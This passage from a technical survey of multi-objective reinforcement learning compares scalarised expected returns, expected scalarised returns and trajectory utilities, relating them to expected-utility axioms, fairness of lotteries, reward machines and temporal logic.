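| Runs averaged | Coin, lower return | Coin, product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 18.75 |
| 15 | 3.95 | 23.33 |
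| 16 | 4.02 | 23.44 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 24.75 |
| SER | 5 | 25 |
| Split, any number of runs | 4 | 16 |

The product converges faster because it is smooth, and its gap from SER is exactly 25/n. The minimum has a kink where the two returns are equal, so even a small imbalance lowers it, and its gap shrinks only as about 4/√n. Even at n = 16, the worse-off user's average return is below 4 in 45 per cent of cases.

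Mutti and colleagues proved a general bound for functions of limited steepness. With high probability, a designer who optimises the infinite-run objective when only n runs count loses at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. The bound does not cover utilities with jumps, for which the n-run objective may not tend to SER. Suppose the utility is the number of users whose average return is at least 5. The coin's SER is 2, because both expected returns are exactly 5. But over n runs, both users reach 5 only if they win equally often, and otherwise only one does. Equal wins become less likely as n grows, so the n-run objective tends to 1.

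Mutti and colleagues also tested how much the difference matters for a single run, in a few very small environments. In one, the agent should spread six steps evenly over three states. The best policy for a single run always does this, because its choices depend on which states it has already visited. The best policy for infinitely many runs chooses at random in every state, so some of its runs are uneven. In another, the agent should divide 12 steps between two states in the same proportions as an expert, one-third and two-thirds. Again, the single-run policy always succeeds and the infinite-run policy sometimes fails.

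### One endless run

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the number of runs stops mattering if each run goes on forever. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, found that whether it matters depends on how the objective weights time and on whether the agent can get stuck.

Suppose the delivery robot works forever and tosses a coin each day to decide whom to serve. The designer cares about each user's long-run average per day. In a single run, both averages are 5 with probability 1, so SER and ESR agree. If the robot instead tosses the coin once and serves the winner forever, the other user gets nothing, and the two criteria disagree as much as before.

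Santos and colleagues proved that, for long-run averages and any bounded, continuous function, one run of a memoryless policy has the same value as infinitely many runs if every deterministic memoryless policy has only one set of states it can end up in for good. If a policy can end up in different sets on different runs, the values may differ.

Under discounting, the difference returns even if the robot tosses a new coin each day, because the first few days get most of the weight. With γ = 0.9, a discounted average of daily tosses varies as much as an ordinary average of 19 tosses. Santos and colleagues showed that, for a large class of curved functions, the gap under discounting between n runs and infinitely many is at least a multiple of 1/n, and that this multiple grows with the variation between runs. When they added a little noise to three small environments, so that the agent could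 jump from any state to any other, the gap vanished for long-run averages but remained under discounting.

### When each criterion is appropriate

Counting runs is therefore an unreliable way to choose between SER and ESR. The original advice, in the 2013 survey, recommends SER if the policy will run many times "and return accumulates across episodes" (runs), for example because the same user benefits each time. Later versions often omit the condition about accumulation. ESR is more appropriate if the policy will run only a few times or if each run is for a different user.

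For example, a hospital may use the same policy for thousands of patients, but each patient goes through it once. The survey describes a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. This policy may look excellent on average, but each patient is likely to be unhappy with their own treatment. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) keeps the survey's condition. It treats the choice between the utility of the average and the average of the utilities as one case of a broader choice, whether to summarise the uncertainty in each objective and then combine the objectives, or to combine them first.

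Even if the same person benefits from every run, the average may not be what they care about. The literature uses commuting to illustrate both criteria. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses it for SER, with an employee who wants to spend less time travelling and accepts that the car will occasionally be slow. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses it for ESR, with someone who has to arrive on time every day. Both are right, because hours of travel add up over a year, but arriving early on Wednesday does not make up for missing a meeting on Tuesday. Vamplew and colleagues give a better version of the advice, which is to use ESR if the outcome of each episode matters and SER if the average outcome does.

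The choice between SER and ESR also depends on what the designer treats as one run. Hayes and colleagues recommend SER for a power plant with a yearly limit on emissions, and ESR for one that is fined for each day it exceeds a daily limit. But if a run is a day, the yearly limit applies to the actual total of 365 runs, so SER is only an approximation. If a run is a year, the yearly limit calls for ESR, and the daily fines are rewards for individual steps.

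One reason to use SER even for a policy that will run only once is fairness of chances. Suppose the robot has one indivisible parcel, worth 10 to whichever user gets it. If it always gives the parcel to the first user, the returns are (10, 0), and if it tosses a coin, they are (10, 0) or (0, 10). With the minimum as the utility, ESR scores both policies 0, while SER scores the first 0 and the coin toss 5. SER's ranking fits the common view that a fair draw is better than favouritism when only one person can win. The expected returns here measure each user's chance of getting the parcel, so the argument holds even if there will never be another one.

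This argument is harder to accept when the robot can divide the benefit. SER prefers the coin to the split even on a single run, although the coin leaves one user with nothing and the split gives both 4. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) has a similar example, in which the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the returns. An even mixture of two lopsided actions scores log 25 under SER and log 9 under ESR, while a balanced action scores log 16 under both, so SER prefers the mixture and ESR prefers the balanced action. A designer who uses SER because the same users will come back many times can drop it when they won't, but one who uses it for fairness of chances has to decide whether equal chances are worth more than a guaranteed share. Preferring a lottery to each of its outcomes also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

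Another reason is that some goals are about probabilities. Ding and colleagues study an environment in which a spaceship delivers a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. The ship should have at least an 88 per cent chance of success and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so this requirement is about the expected return on a signal that equals 1 for success, even if the ship flies only once. On each leg, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the slower indirect route always succeeds. (The ship can also teleport, which takes no time but fails more often.) The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which has a 90 per cent chance of success and an average time of 14.5. Flying directly both ways would lower the chance to 81 per cent. But if the ship had flown out indirectly, it could return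 directly and still have a 90 per cent chance. The right choice for the return leg therefore depends on the risk the ship took on the way out, even though it has already arrived safely. As Ding and colleagues point out, an agent under SER must consider all the trajectories that its policy could have produced, not only the one it is on.

When a designer constrains an expected return, individual runs can still violate the constraint. In the earlier example of an agent that starts in a left or a right state, the best policy meets its constraint on average but breaks it whenever the agent starts on the left and moves right, which happens on a quarter of runs.

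### Utility at every step

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third criterion, the return of scalarised rewards (RSR). It applies the utility to the vector of rewards at each step and then adds up the results:

RSR = E[u(R at time 0) + γu(R at time 1) + γ²u(R at time 2) + …]

This is an ordinary Markov reward, since u(R) is a single number for each transition. It suits harms that happen at once, such as injuries from a car crash, where one violent impact may be much worse than many gentle ones with the same total force. It can be too strict when the goal is balance between users. If the robot gives 10 to the first user on Monday and 10 to the second on Tuesday, RSR with the minimum scores each day 0, although both users have received 10 by the end of the run.

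Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three criteria. Their example is exposure to toxic substances, where a large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month and a small average dose over years can each do harm. They simulated a company in which three employees divide three tasks among themselves every day for 30 days. The employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and the tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. An employee's daily dose is toxicity × (1 − skill), plus noise. Each employee's utility falls from about 1 to about 0 as their dose passes a threshold of 25 for a day or 400 for a month, and the total utility is the sum over the three employees.

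They trained a policy for each criterion with a different algorithm, and a fourth policy for the product of all three utilities. They used three random seeds per method and compared the distributions of doses over 50 runs:

- The ESR policy rotated the tasks and kept everyone's monthly dose around 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit.
- The SER policy kept the first two employees below 400 by rotating them, and sacrificed the third.
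- The RSR policy rarely switched tasks and gave employees work that matched their skill.
- The combined policy gave the most toxic task to the third employee even more often than the SER policy did.

Mertens and colleagues take the sacrifice as a sign that the company can't keep everyone safe and needs more staff or better protection. A short calculation confirms this. Dividing an employee's average dose by one minus their skill gives the toxicity of their task, and the three toxicities always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three employees received exactly 400 in a month, the total toxicity would be only 400/0.25 + 400/0.4 + 400/0.8 = 3,100. So under any schedule, at least one employee has an expected monthly dose above 400.

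The experiment is weaker evidence that SER and ESR lead to different schedules. Suppose the first employee always does the task of middle toxicity, the second the safest and the third the most toxic. Without noise, their monthly doses are 187.5, 120 and 1,680, and the monthly utility is about 1.98 under both criteria. If all three employees are at the threshold, the utility is only 1.5. The noise changes these figures only slightly, so the balanced schedule is not the best one even under ESR. The difference between the two trained policies probably comes from the training algorithms.

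The case for several timescales holds without that comparison. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled the safest, the average daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all well below the daily limit of 25. But the first employee's monthly dose is 525, which breaks the monthly limit. Mertens and colleagues give radiotherapy as a real example, since each session has to spare the surrounding organs and the total dose has to kill the tumour. They also note that toxicologists study exposure over periods of up to 90 days, or about three runs of the simulation in their paper. That corresponds to Mutti and colleagues' objective with n = 3, so three criteria may not be enough either.

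### When the utility function is unknown

If a designer knows only that higher returns are better, they may want to discard every policy that could not be the best choice for any such utility. Under SER, comparing average returns is enough. The coin's average returns of (5, 5) are higher than the split's (4, 4) on both signals, so the designer can discard the split. Under ESR this would be a mistake, because the split is better if the utility is the minimum of the two returns. More generally, the policies with the best trade-offs between average returns may not include every policy that is optimal under ESR (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*).

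Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed ESR dominance, which compares whole distributions of returns by extending first-order stochastic dominance from economics. With one signal, policy X dominates policy Y if, for every level z, X is at least as likely as Y to give a return above z. Every increasing utility then has at least as high an average under X. With several signals, X dominates Y if, for every set of levels, X is no more likely than Y to give returns that are all at or below those levels. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) uses the same kind of test. Neither the coin nor the split dominates the other, because the probability that the returns are at most (4, 4) is 0 for the coin and 1 for the split, while the probability that they are at most (10, 0) is ½ for the coin and 0 for the split.

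With several signals, however, this test can discard a policy that some users would prefer. Compare the coin with a policy that gives both users 10 or both users nothing, with equal chance. The probability that both returns are 0 is ½ for this policy and 0 for the coin, and the coin never has the higher probability at any other levels, so the coin dominates. But if the utility is the lower return, the coin's ESR is 0 and the other policy's is 5. (Adding a small multiple of the total return makes the utility strictly increasing and doesn't change the result.)

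## Trajectory utilities and the independence axiom

Under ESR, the utility of a run depends only on its returns. A trajectory utility removes that restriction. It is any function u that gives each whole trajectory ξ a number, and it ranks policies by the average of that number over the trajectories they produce:

J(π) = E[u(ξ)].

For example, a designer could give a utility of 1 to runs in which a robot visits the kitchen exactly twice, and 0 to all others. Subramani and colleagues show that trajectory utilities include four other formalisms:

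- ESR is the case in which u(ξ) is a function of the returns of ξ.
- For a reward machine, u(ξ) is the discounted sum of the machine's rewards. The trajectory determines the machine's state at every step, and therefore every reward.
- For an LTL formula, u(ξ) is 1 if the formula is true of ξ and 0 if it is false, so the average is the probability that the formula comes out true.
- For limit-average reward, u(ξ) is the long-run average of reward per step along ξ.

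The proof for limit-average reward wrongly assumes that bounded rewards always have a long-run average. If a run earns 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight and so on, its average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The result still holds, because a memoryless policy in a finite environment produces runs without a long-run average with probability 0, so the designer can give them any utility.

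Trajectory utilities can also express the exclusive-or task. The designer gives a utility of 1 to runs whose first two actions differ, and 0 to the rest.

### How one return can encode a whole run

Subramani and colleagues proved that ESR can express every trajectory utility, even with a single reward signal. In this formalism, the designer chooses one Markov reward, one discount factor and one function f, and ranks policies by E[f(G)], where G is the return. The designer can choose the rewards so that no two trajectories have the same return. The function f can then map each return to the utility of the trajectory that produced it.

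The dock example has this property. The robot gets a return of 4 if it leaves at once, 3 if it stays once, 2.5 if it stays twice and 2 if it never leaves. If the designer wants the robot to stay exactly once, f can be 1 at a return of 3 and 0 everywhere else.

For the general case, suppose there are n possible transitions. We give them the rewards 0, 1, …, n − 1 and choose a discount factor below 1/n. Let t be the first time at which two different trajectories differ.

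1. At time t the rewards differ by at least 1, which makes a difference of at least γ^t to the returns.
2. At each later time the rewards differ by at most n − 1. All the later steps together make a difference of at most (n − 1)(γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …), which equals γ^t × (n − 1)γ/(1 − γ).
3. Since γ is below 1/n, (n − 1)γ is less than 1 − γ. The later steps therefore can't cancel the difference at time t, and the two returns differ.

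Decimal notation works similarly, with digits in place of rewards. With ten transitions and γ = 1/10, the rewards 0, 9, 9, 9, … and 1, 0, 0, 0, … would both give a return of 1, just as 0.999… equals 1. The discount factor γ must be strictly below 1/n to prevent such ties.

This encoding requires a very small discount factor even in a small environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are up to 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transitions, because a transition includes the next state, so the discount factor must be below 1/400. (With only one possible starting state, a factor below 1/40 would be enough, since at most 4 × 10 transitions are possible from any state.) A discount factor normally reflects how much the designer cares about the future, but this encoding uses it only as the base of a number system.

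Computing f also requires the return to unlimited precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, enough for about 9 × 10¹⁵ different codes. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ sequences of six transitions, so a rounded return cannot record the seventh. To express limit-average reward, f has to jump between different values within arbitrarily small intervals, because two runs can agree for their first million steps and still have different long-run averages.

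Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this and write that, in many practical situations, it would be reasonable to treat trajectory utilities as more expressive than functions of several returns, and such functions as more expressive than functions of one return. They suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision, or with only continuous or increasing functions.

The encoding works because f acts on each run before averaging. An outer function acts only on the expected return, which is already an average over the codes of many runs.

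### What trajectory utilities cannot express

Suppose a robot chooses between actions A and B at the start, and each action leads to one possible run. The designer wants the robot to take A with probability at least ½ and is otherwise indifferent. An outer function f, applied to the expected return, can express this. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected return is the probability p of taking A, and f(p) is 1 if p is at least ½ and 0 otherwise.

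Subramani and colleagues proved that no trajectory utility gives the same ordering. Let u(A) and u(B) be the utilities of the two runs.

- A robot that always takes A has to rank above one that always takes B, so u(A) > u(B).
- A robot that always takes A has to tie with one that tosses a fair coin, so u(A) = ½u(A) + ½u(B), which means u(A) = u(B).

This ordering treats 49 and 50 per cent as completely different but 50 and 100 per cent as equivalent. Few designers would want exactly that, but the earlier requirement that a spaceship have at least an 88 per cent chance of success also sets a threshold on a probability.

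The contradiction arises because averages are linear. Write L for a trajectory lottery, the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces. If L is a mixture of two other lotteries, L = pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂, then

J(L) = pJ(L₁) + (1 − p)J(L₂).

Under a trajectory utility, a mixture can never score higher than both of its parts, or lower than both. So a trajectory utility cannot rank tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people gets a parcel above giving it to either person outright. It also cannot rank a robot that chooses between two routes at random below both a robot that always takes the first and one that always takes the second.

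The expected return of a Markov reward is also linear, but in the occupancy measure, which leaves out the order of events. At the dock, the occupancy measures of the memoryless policies lie on a straight line, but their trajectory lotteries don't. If the designer wants exactly one stay, a robot that leaves with probability p at each step succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, so the best memoryless policy is random. That doesn't contradict linearity in the trajectory lottery, because the random policy is not a mixture of always staying and leaving at once. It can stay once or twice and then leave, which neither of those policies does.

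A robot with memory could simply stay once and then leave, and succeed every time. In general, an agent with memory never needs to randomise under a trajectory utility, because any random way of acting is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of those does as well as the mixture. Objectives computed from expected returns are the other way round: they may require randomness but never memory. (If policies are memoryless and the designer can use enough reward signals, functions of expected returns can express every trajectory utility, so the gap is in one direction only.)

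### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences between lotteries amount to maximising an average utility. Their theorem is the starting point both for *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and for *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops axioms for lexicographic objectives. Let A, B and C be lotteries over trajectories, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. There are four axioms:

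- Completeness: for any A and B, the designer prefers one to the other or is indifferent. Indifference is a judgement that the two are equally good, which is different from having no view.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
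- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* illustrates independence with two coins that have the same bias. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however likely the chocolate is.

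The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if ranking by the average of some utility function u gives the same preferences. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Every objective in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues gives a complete and transitive ranking, so only continuity and independence are in question. They conclude that if an environment has finitely many possible trajectories, any ordering of lotteries that trajectory utilities can't express must break one of those two axioms. (The ordering has to cover every lottery over the trajectories. Memoryless policies may produce only some of them.)

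Max-min violates independence. Giving the indivisible parcel, worth 10, to the first user and giving it to the second both score 0, so they tie. Under independence, the two options would still tie after each was mixed, half and half, with giving the parcel to the first user. But mixing leaves the first option unchanged, with a score of 0, and turns the second into a fair coin toss between the users, which scores 5.

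Max-min satisfies continuity, as does any continuous function of expected returns. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score of the mixture changes continuously from that of C to that of A, so it must equal the score of B at some p. If such an objective isn't equivalent to a trajectory utility, the axiom it violates is independence.

Constrained maximisation breaks both. Routes A, B and C have returns of (9, 1), (5, 4) and (3, 8), and they score 4, 7 and 3 when the first return has to reach 4, so A beats C. If A and C are each mixed half and half with A, A still scores 4, but the mix of C and A has expected returns of (6, 4.5) and scores 7.5, which reverses the preference.

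The score also violates continuity. A fair toss between B and C has returns (4, 6), which just reaches the threshold, and scores 9. Since route B scores 7 and route C scores 3, continuity requires some mixture of the toss and C to be exactly as good as B. But if the robot mixes in any C, the first return and the score both drop below 4, so no mixture scores 7.

Lexicographic priority satisfies independence, because it compares expected returns one at a time and each is linear in the probabilities, but it violates continuity. Suppose three lotteries have expected returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), from best to worst. A mixture that gives the best lottery with probability p and the worst otherwise has expected returns of (p, 0). Continuity requires this mixture to tie with the middle lottery at some p, but it wins whenever p is above 0 and loses when p is 0.

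| Objective | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Can fail | Holds |
| Threshold counting | Can fail | Can fail with two or more thresholds |
| Constrained maximisation | Can fail | Can fail |
| Lexicographic priority | Holds | Can fail |

### The further axiom for Markov reward

The four axioms yield a trajectory utility but not a Markov reward. One can always turn a utility into step-by-step rewards by setting each step's reward to the amount by which the latest transition changes the utility of the run so far, but that reward may depend on the entire history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds a fifth axiom that removes this dependence.

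Write t·A for the lottery in which transition t happens first and A follows. The axiom gives each transition a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and in terms of utilities it requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting the same transition in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. It requires indifference between two lotteries. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and the other gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise.

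Taking B to be the empty history, with utility 0, gives a Markov reward. The equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so the reward for a transition is the utility of that transition alone, and γ(t) discounts everything after it. The converse also holds, and the proof has a computer-checked version in Lean.

The exclusive-or task violates the fifth axiom. After action x in state 1, the designer prefers y to x in state 2, but after action y in state 1, the designer prefers x to y. The first transition reverses the preference between the same two futures, which no nonnegative γ(t) allows. The task is compatible with the other four axioms, since a trajectory utility expresses it. Max-min violates independence, which is one of those four, so no extra information about a run's history can turn it into a reward.

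Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already used the four axioms and a "memoryless" condition to derive, for each transition, a reward and a factor that multiplies the future return. The condition is that A is at least as good as B if and only if t·A is at least as good as t·B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that this condition is equivalent to its fifth axiom with any non-negative γ(t), including values above 1. Both results allow the discount to differ between transitions, so, as Subramani and colleagues note, they apply to a broader class of objectives than Markov reward with one constant discount factor.

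*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also defines goals independently of environments. Preferences are over histories in general, and an environment only limits which lotteries over histories an agent can bring about. A designer who writes a new objective for each environment doesn't have to satisfy this condition.

### Fair lotteries

The axioms tell a designer what max-min gives up, but not whether giving it up is a mistake. Economists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly in connection with social policy. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. As Skalse and Abate present it, his theorem has three premises:

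1. Each individual has a utility function and ranks lotteries by its average.
2. The group as a whole also has a utility function and ranks lotteries by its average.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that premise 3 holds for every lottery over them. Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums of rewards needed a separate proof because an environment can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

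For two users whose utilities are their returns, the theorem rules out both versions of max-min. The SER version breaks premise 2 because it violates independence, while the ESR version satisfies premise 2 but breaks premise 3. Suppose the choice is between a fair coin toss for a parcel worth 10 and a guaranteed 5 for each user. Both users expect 5 either way, so they are indifferent, but ESR max-min prefers the guarantee because the lower return averages 5 under the guarantee and 0 under the toss. A designer who wants an objective other than a weighted sum has to decide which premise to reject.

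The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 2 in 1967 with the case of a good that only one of two people can have. Bradley and Stefánsson set out the argument in detail in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. If the outcome is equally good whichever person gets the good, then tossing a coin to decide leads to an equally good outcome whether it lands heads or tails. A principle called State Dominance then requires indifference between tossing the coin and giving the good directly to either person. Yet many people think the toss is better because it is fairer.

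Bradley and Stefánsson argue that preferring the toss is rationally permissible but not required. In their view, chances have value in themselves, and a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If a chance p of getting the parcel is worth √p, for instance, a fair toss is worth about 0.71 to each person, or 1.41 in total, while giving the parcel directly to one person is worth 1 in total. The total is a nonlinear function of two expected returns.

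In a 1975 reply to critics, Harsanyi maintained that moral and political decisions deserve no exemption from the axioms, because people who decide on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than those who decide for themselves. This is a good reason not to excuse policymakers from rational standards, but it doesn't show that independence is one of those standards. Someone who thinks fair chances matter is claiming that two options with equally good outcomes can still differ in an important way, not asking for an exemption.

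One could also keep independence and count the toss as part of the outcome. In reinforcement learning, this is possible only if the trajectory records the toss. If the environment contains a coin that the robot can toss, a run with a toss is a different trajectory from one without, and a trajectory utility can favour runs in which the robot tosses the coin and follows the result. But if the robot randomises through its own action probabilities, the trajectory does not record those probabilities. A run in which the second user loses a fair draw is then identical to a run in which the robot always favours the first user.

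Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to drop the independence axiom or redescribe the outcomes. The drawback of redescribing them is that almost any preference satisfies the axiom if an outcome can include anything the designer cares about.

### Tossing the coin again

Another argument for independence is that agents who violate it don't stick to their plans. Suppose the delivery robot uses max-min and the parcel is worth 10 to whichever user receives it. Handing it over directly scores 0 and tossing a coin scores 5, so the robot tosses, and the first user wins. When the robot compares its options again, handing the parcel to the first user scores 0, because the returns are (10, 0), while another toss scores 5. So the robot tosses again, and it has the same reason to do so after every toss.

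Suppose each toss reduces the value of the parcel by 1. The first toss scores 4.5, because it leaves a parcel worth 9 and gives each user a half-chance of receiving it. After that toss, delivery scores 0 and another toss scores 4, so the robot tosses again. It continues until it has tossed nine times and the parcel is worth 1.

Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with similar arguments, called money pumps. In a money pump, an agent makes a series of choices that each look good to it but together leave it worse off.

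Whether the robot falls into this trap depends on how it plans. Bradley and Stefánsson describe three ways of choosing. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, and it tosses nine times. A sophisticated agent predicts its own future choices and plans around them. Many decision theorists consider this the rational approach, but it doesn't help here. When the parcel is worth 2, delivery scores 0 and one more toss scores ½, so the robot will toss. When the parcel is worth 3, the robot knows that tossing now will lead to a second toss and a score of ½, which still beats 0. The same reasoning applies back to the start, so the robot knowingly accepts ½ when it could have had 4.5. A resolute agent makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it, so it tosses once, delivers the parcel and gets 4.5.

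According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the charge of inconsistency rests on two assumptions. Consequentialism here means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Reduction means that an agent should value a plan just as it values the single lottery the plan amounts to. They argue that someone who cares about chances can reasonably reject both in the right circumstances. Handing over the parcel after a fair toss isn't the same as handing it over without one, even if the future looks the same from then on.

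Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, also rejected the idea that agents should forget past risks. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, Machina argued that an agent's preferences after an event should follow from its earlier preferences, given the risks it has already borne, so that its earlier and later choices always agree.

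This means the robot judges a second toss as part of the whole plan. If we ignore the cost of tossing, a plan to toss again only if the first user wins gives the first user a one-quarter chance of the parcel and the second user a three-quarters chance. The expected returns are (2.5, 7.5), so the plan scores 2.5. Delivering after one toss scores 5. The robot therefore doesn't toss again, as the second user has already had a fair chance.

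Border and Segal (1994) found a limit to this defence in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*. They proved that, under Machina's definition, preferences that are consistent over time and differentiable come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low enough probability. Suppose the robot maximises the product of the two expected returns, and everything else that might have happened contributes 5 to each. In a branch with a probability of 1 per cent, it has a parcel worth 10. Giving the parcel to the first user makes the returns (5.1, 5), with a product of 25.5, while a toss makes them (5.05, 5.05), with a product of 25.5025. The robot is almost indifferent, although with no other branches the products would have been 0 and 25. So its concern for fairness nearly disappears in unlikely situations. The result doesn't cover max-min, which isn't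 differentiable where the returns are equal. Under max-min, the toss raises the score from 5 to 5.05, while direct delivery leaves it at 5.

An agent that chooses a policy by comparing whole policies, and then follows it without changing it, is resolute by default. It may abandon that policy if it replans partway through a run using only the returns still to come. Standard dynamic programming evaluates states this way, so it can't use max-min as its objective without modification.

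### Fairness across possible worlds

Scott Garrabrant, who has written a series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, defends resolute violations of independence. He averages utilities arithmetically over chance events but geometrically across different people, or across different parts of one person. With two equally weighted people, this ranks options by the product of the two people's expected utilities, so the objective is outer-nonlinear.

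His main example is a couple deciding where to live. One partner prefers Atlanta and the other prefers Boston. There is also an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be wonderful for the partner who prefers Boston. Some made-up utilities show how the example works:

| City | Partner who prefers Atlanta | Partner who prefers Boston | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
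| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston. But they have to plan before they know about the job. If their fallback is Atlanta, their expected utilities are 1.2 and 8.2, with a product of 9.84. If it is Boston, they are 1 and 8.6, with a product of 8.6. They therefore plan to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference.

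Garrabrant argues that a trader could not profit from this by waiting until the offer falls through and then charging a small fee to exchange Atlanta for Boston. The couple would refuse because they still count the worlds in which they went to California, and Atlanta is fair in view of those worlds. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, concludes more generally that dropping independence does not make an agent exploitable. That is right for resolute agents like this couple, but not for the robot that keeps tossing its coin, even when the robot can foresee what it will do.

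The example is less convincing if the partners can compensate each other. Both might be better off moving to Boston if the partner who prefers it made up for the other's loss. Garrabrant made the decision a large one so that compensation wouldn't be easy. One can also object that the couple is following a bargaining rule, and that Harsanyi's premise 2 was never meant for bargains.

Even without compensation, the plan is hard on the partner who hoped for California, who loses the job and then has to give up Boston as well, in return for a chance that came to nothing. A designer who applies max-min to expected returns demands the same sacrifice from a user who loses a fair toss.

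## Reward machines and temporal logic compared with functions of expected returns

A designer can't write down an arbitrary trajectory utility, because that would require specifying a number for every infinite run. Reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each give some of these utilities a finite description. Both can refer to the order of events within a run, so they can express goals that a single expected return can't. But they can't express some goals that a function of one expected return expresses easily.

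### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton with finitely many states, including a start state, that runs alongside the agent. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it over a set of events that the agent can detect. At each step, the machine reads which events are happening, moves to its next state and outputs the reward function that applies to the agent's latest transition. Policies are ranked by the expected discounted sum of the resulting rewards.

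In their main example, a robot in an office has to fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on any decorations. This machine describes the task:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee (start) | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Desk | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |

If no entry in the table applies, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The reward for arriving at the desk is 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so it depends on more than the current transition. A machine with only one state gives an ordinary Markov reward.

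A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so its memory is limited. It can reward a robot for its third visit to the kitchen, but not for having visited the kitchen exactly as often as the garage, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, the reward can depend on the past only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are the patterns that a finite automaton can recognise.

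### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is built from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". The designer combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with four temporal operators:

- "Next p" is true if p is true at the next step.
- "Always p" is true if p is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually p" is true if p is true now or at some later step.
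- "p until q" is true if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that.

A policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If p means that the car is turning into the station, the formula is

(not p) until (p and next always not p).

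The formula requires the car to visit the station exactly once. Suppose that whenever the car is on the road, it can either drive on or turn in to the station, and that the station leads back to the road. A memoryless policy is then a fixed probability of turning in. If that probability is 0, the car never visits the station, and if it is positive, the car keeps returning forever. Every memoryless policy therefore scores 0, although a car with memory could satisfy the formula every time.

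The coffee task can also be written as a formula:

(not decoration) until (coffee and ((not decoration) until desk)).

This formula and the reward machine above describe the same successful runs, but they can rank policies differently because the machine discounts its reward. Suppose a careful robot always delivers the coffee after 20 steps, while a hasty one delivers it after 10 steps half the time and otherwise breaks a decoration. The formula scores them 1 and 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the machine scores the careful robot 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the hasty one ½ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. With γ = 0.99, the scores are about 0.82 and 0.45, so the careful robot ranks higher, as it does under the formula.

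### Checking all three rooms

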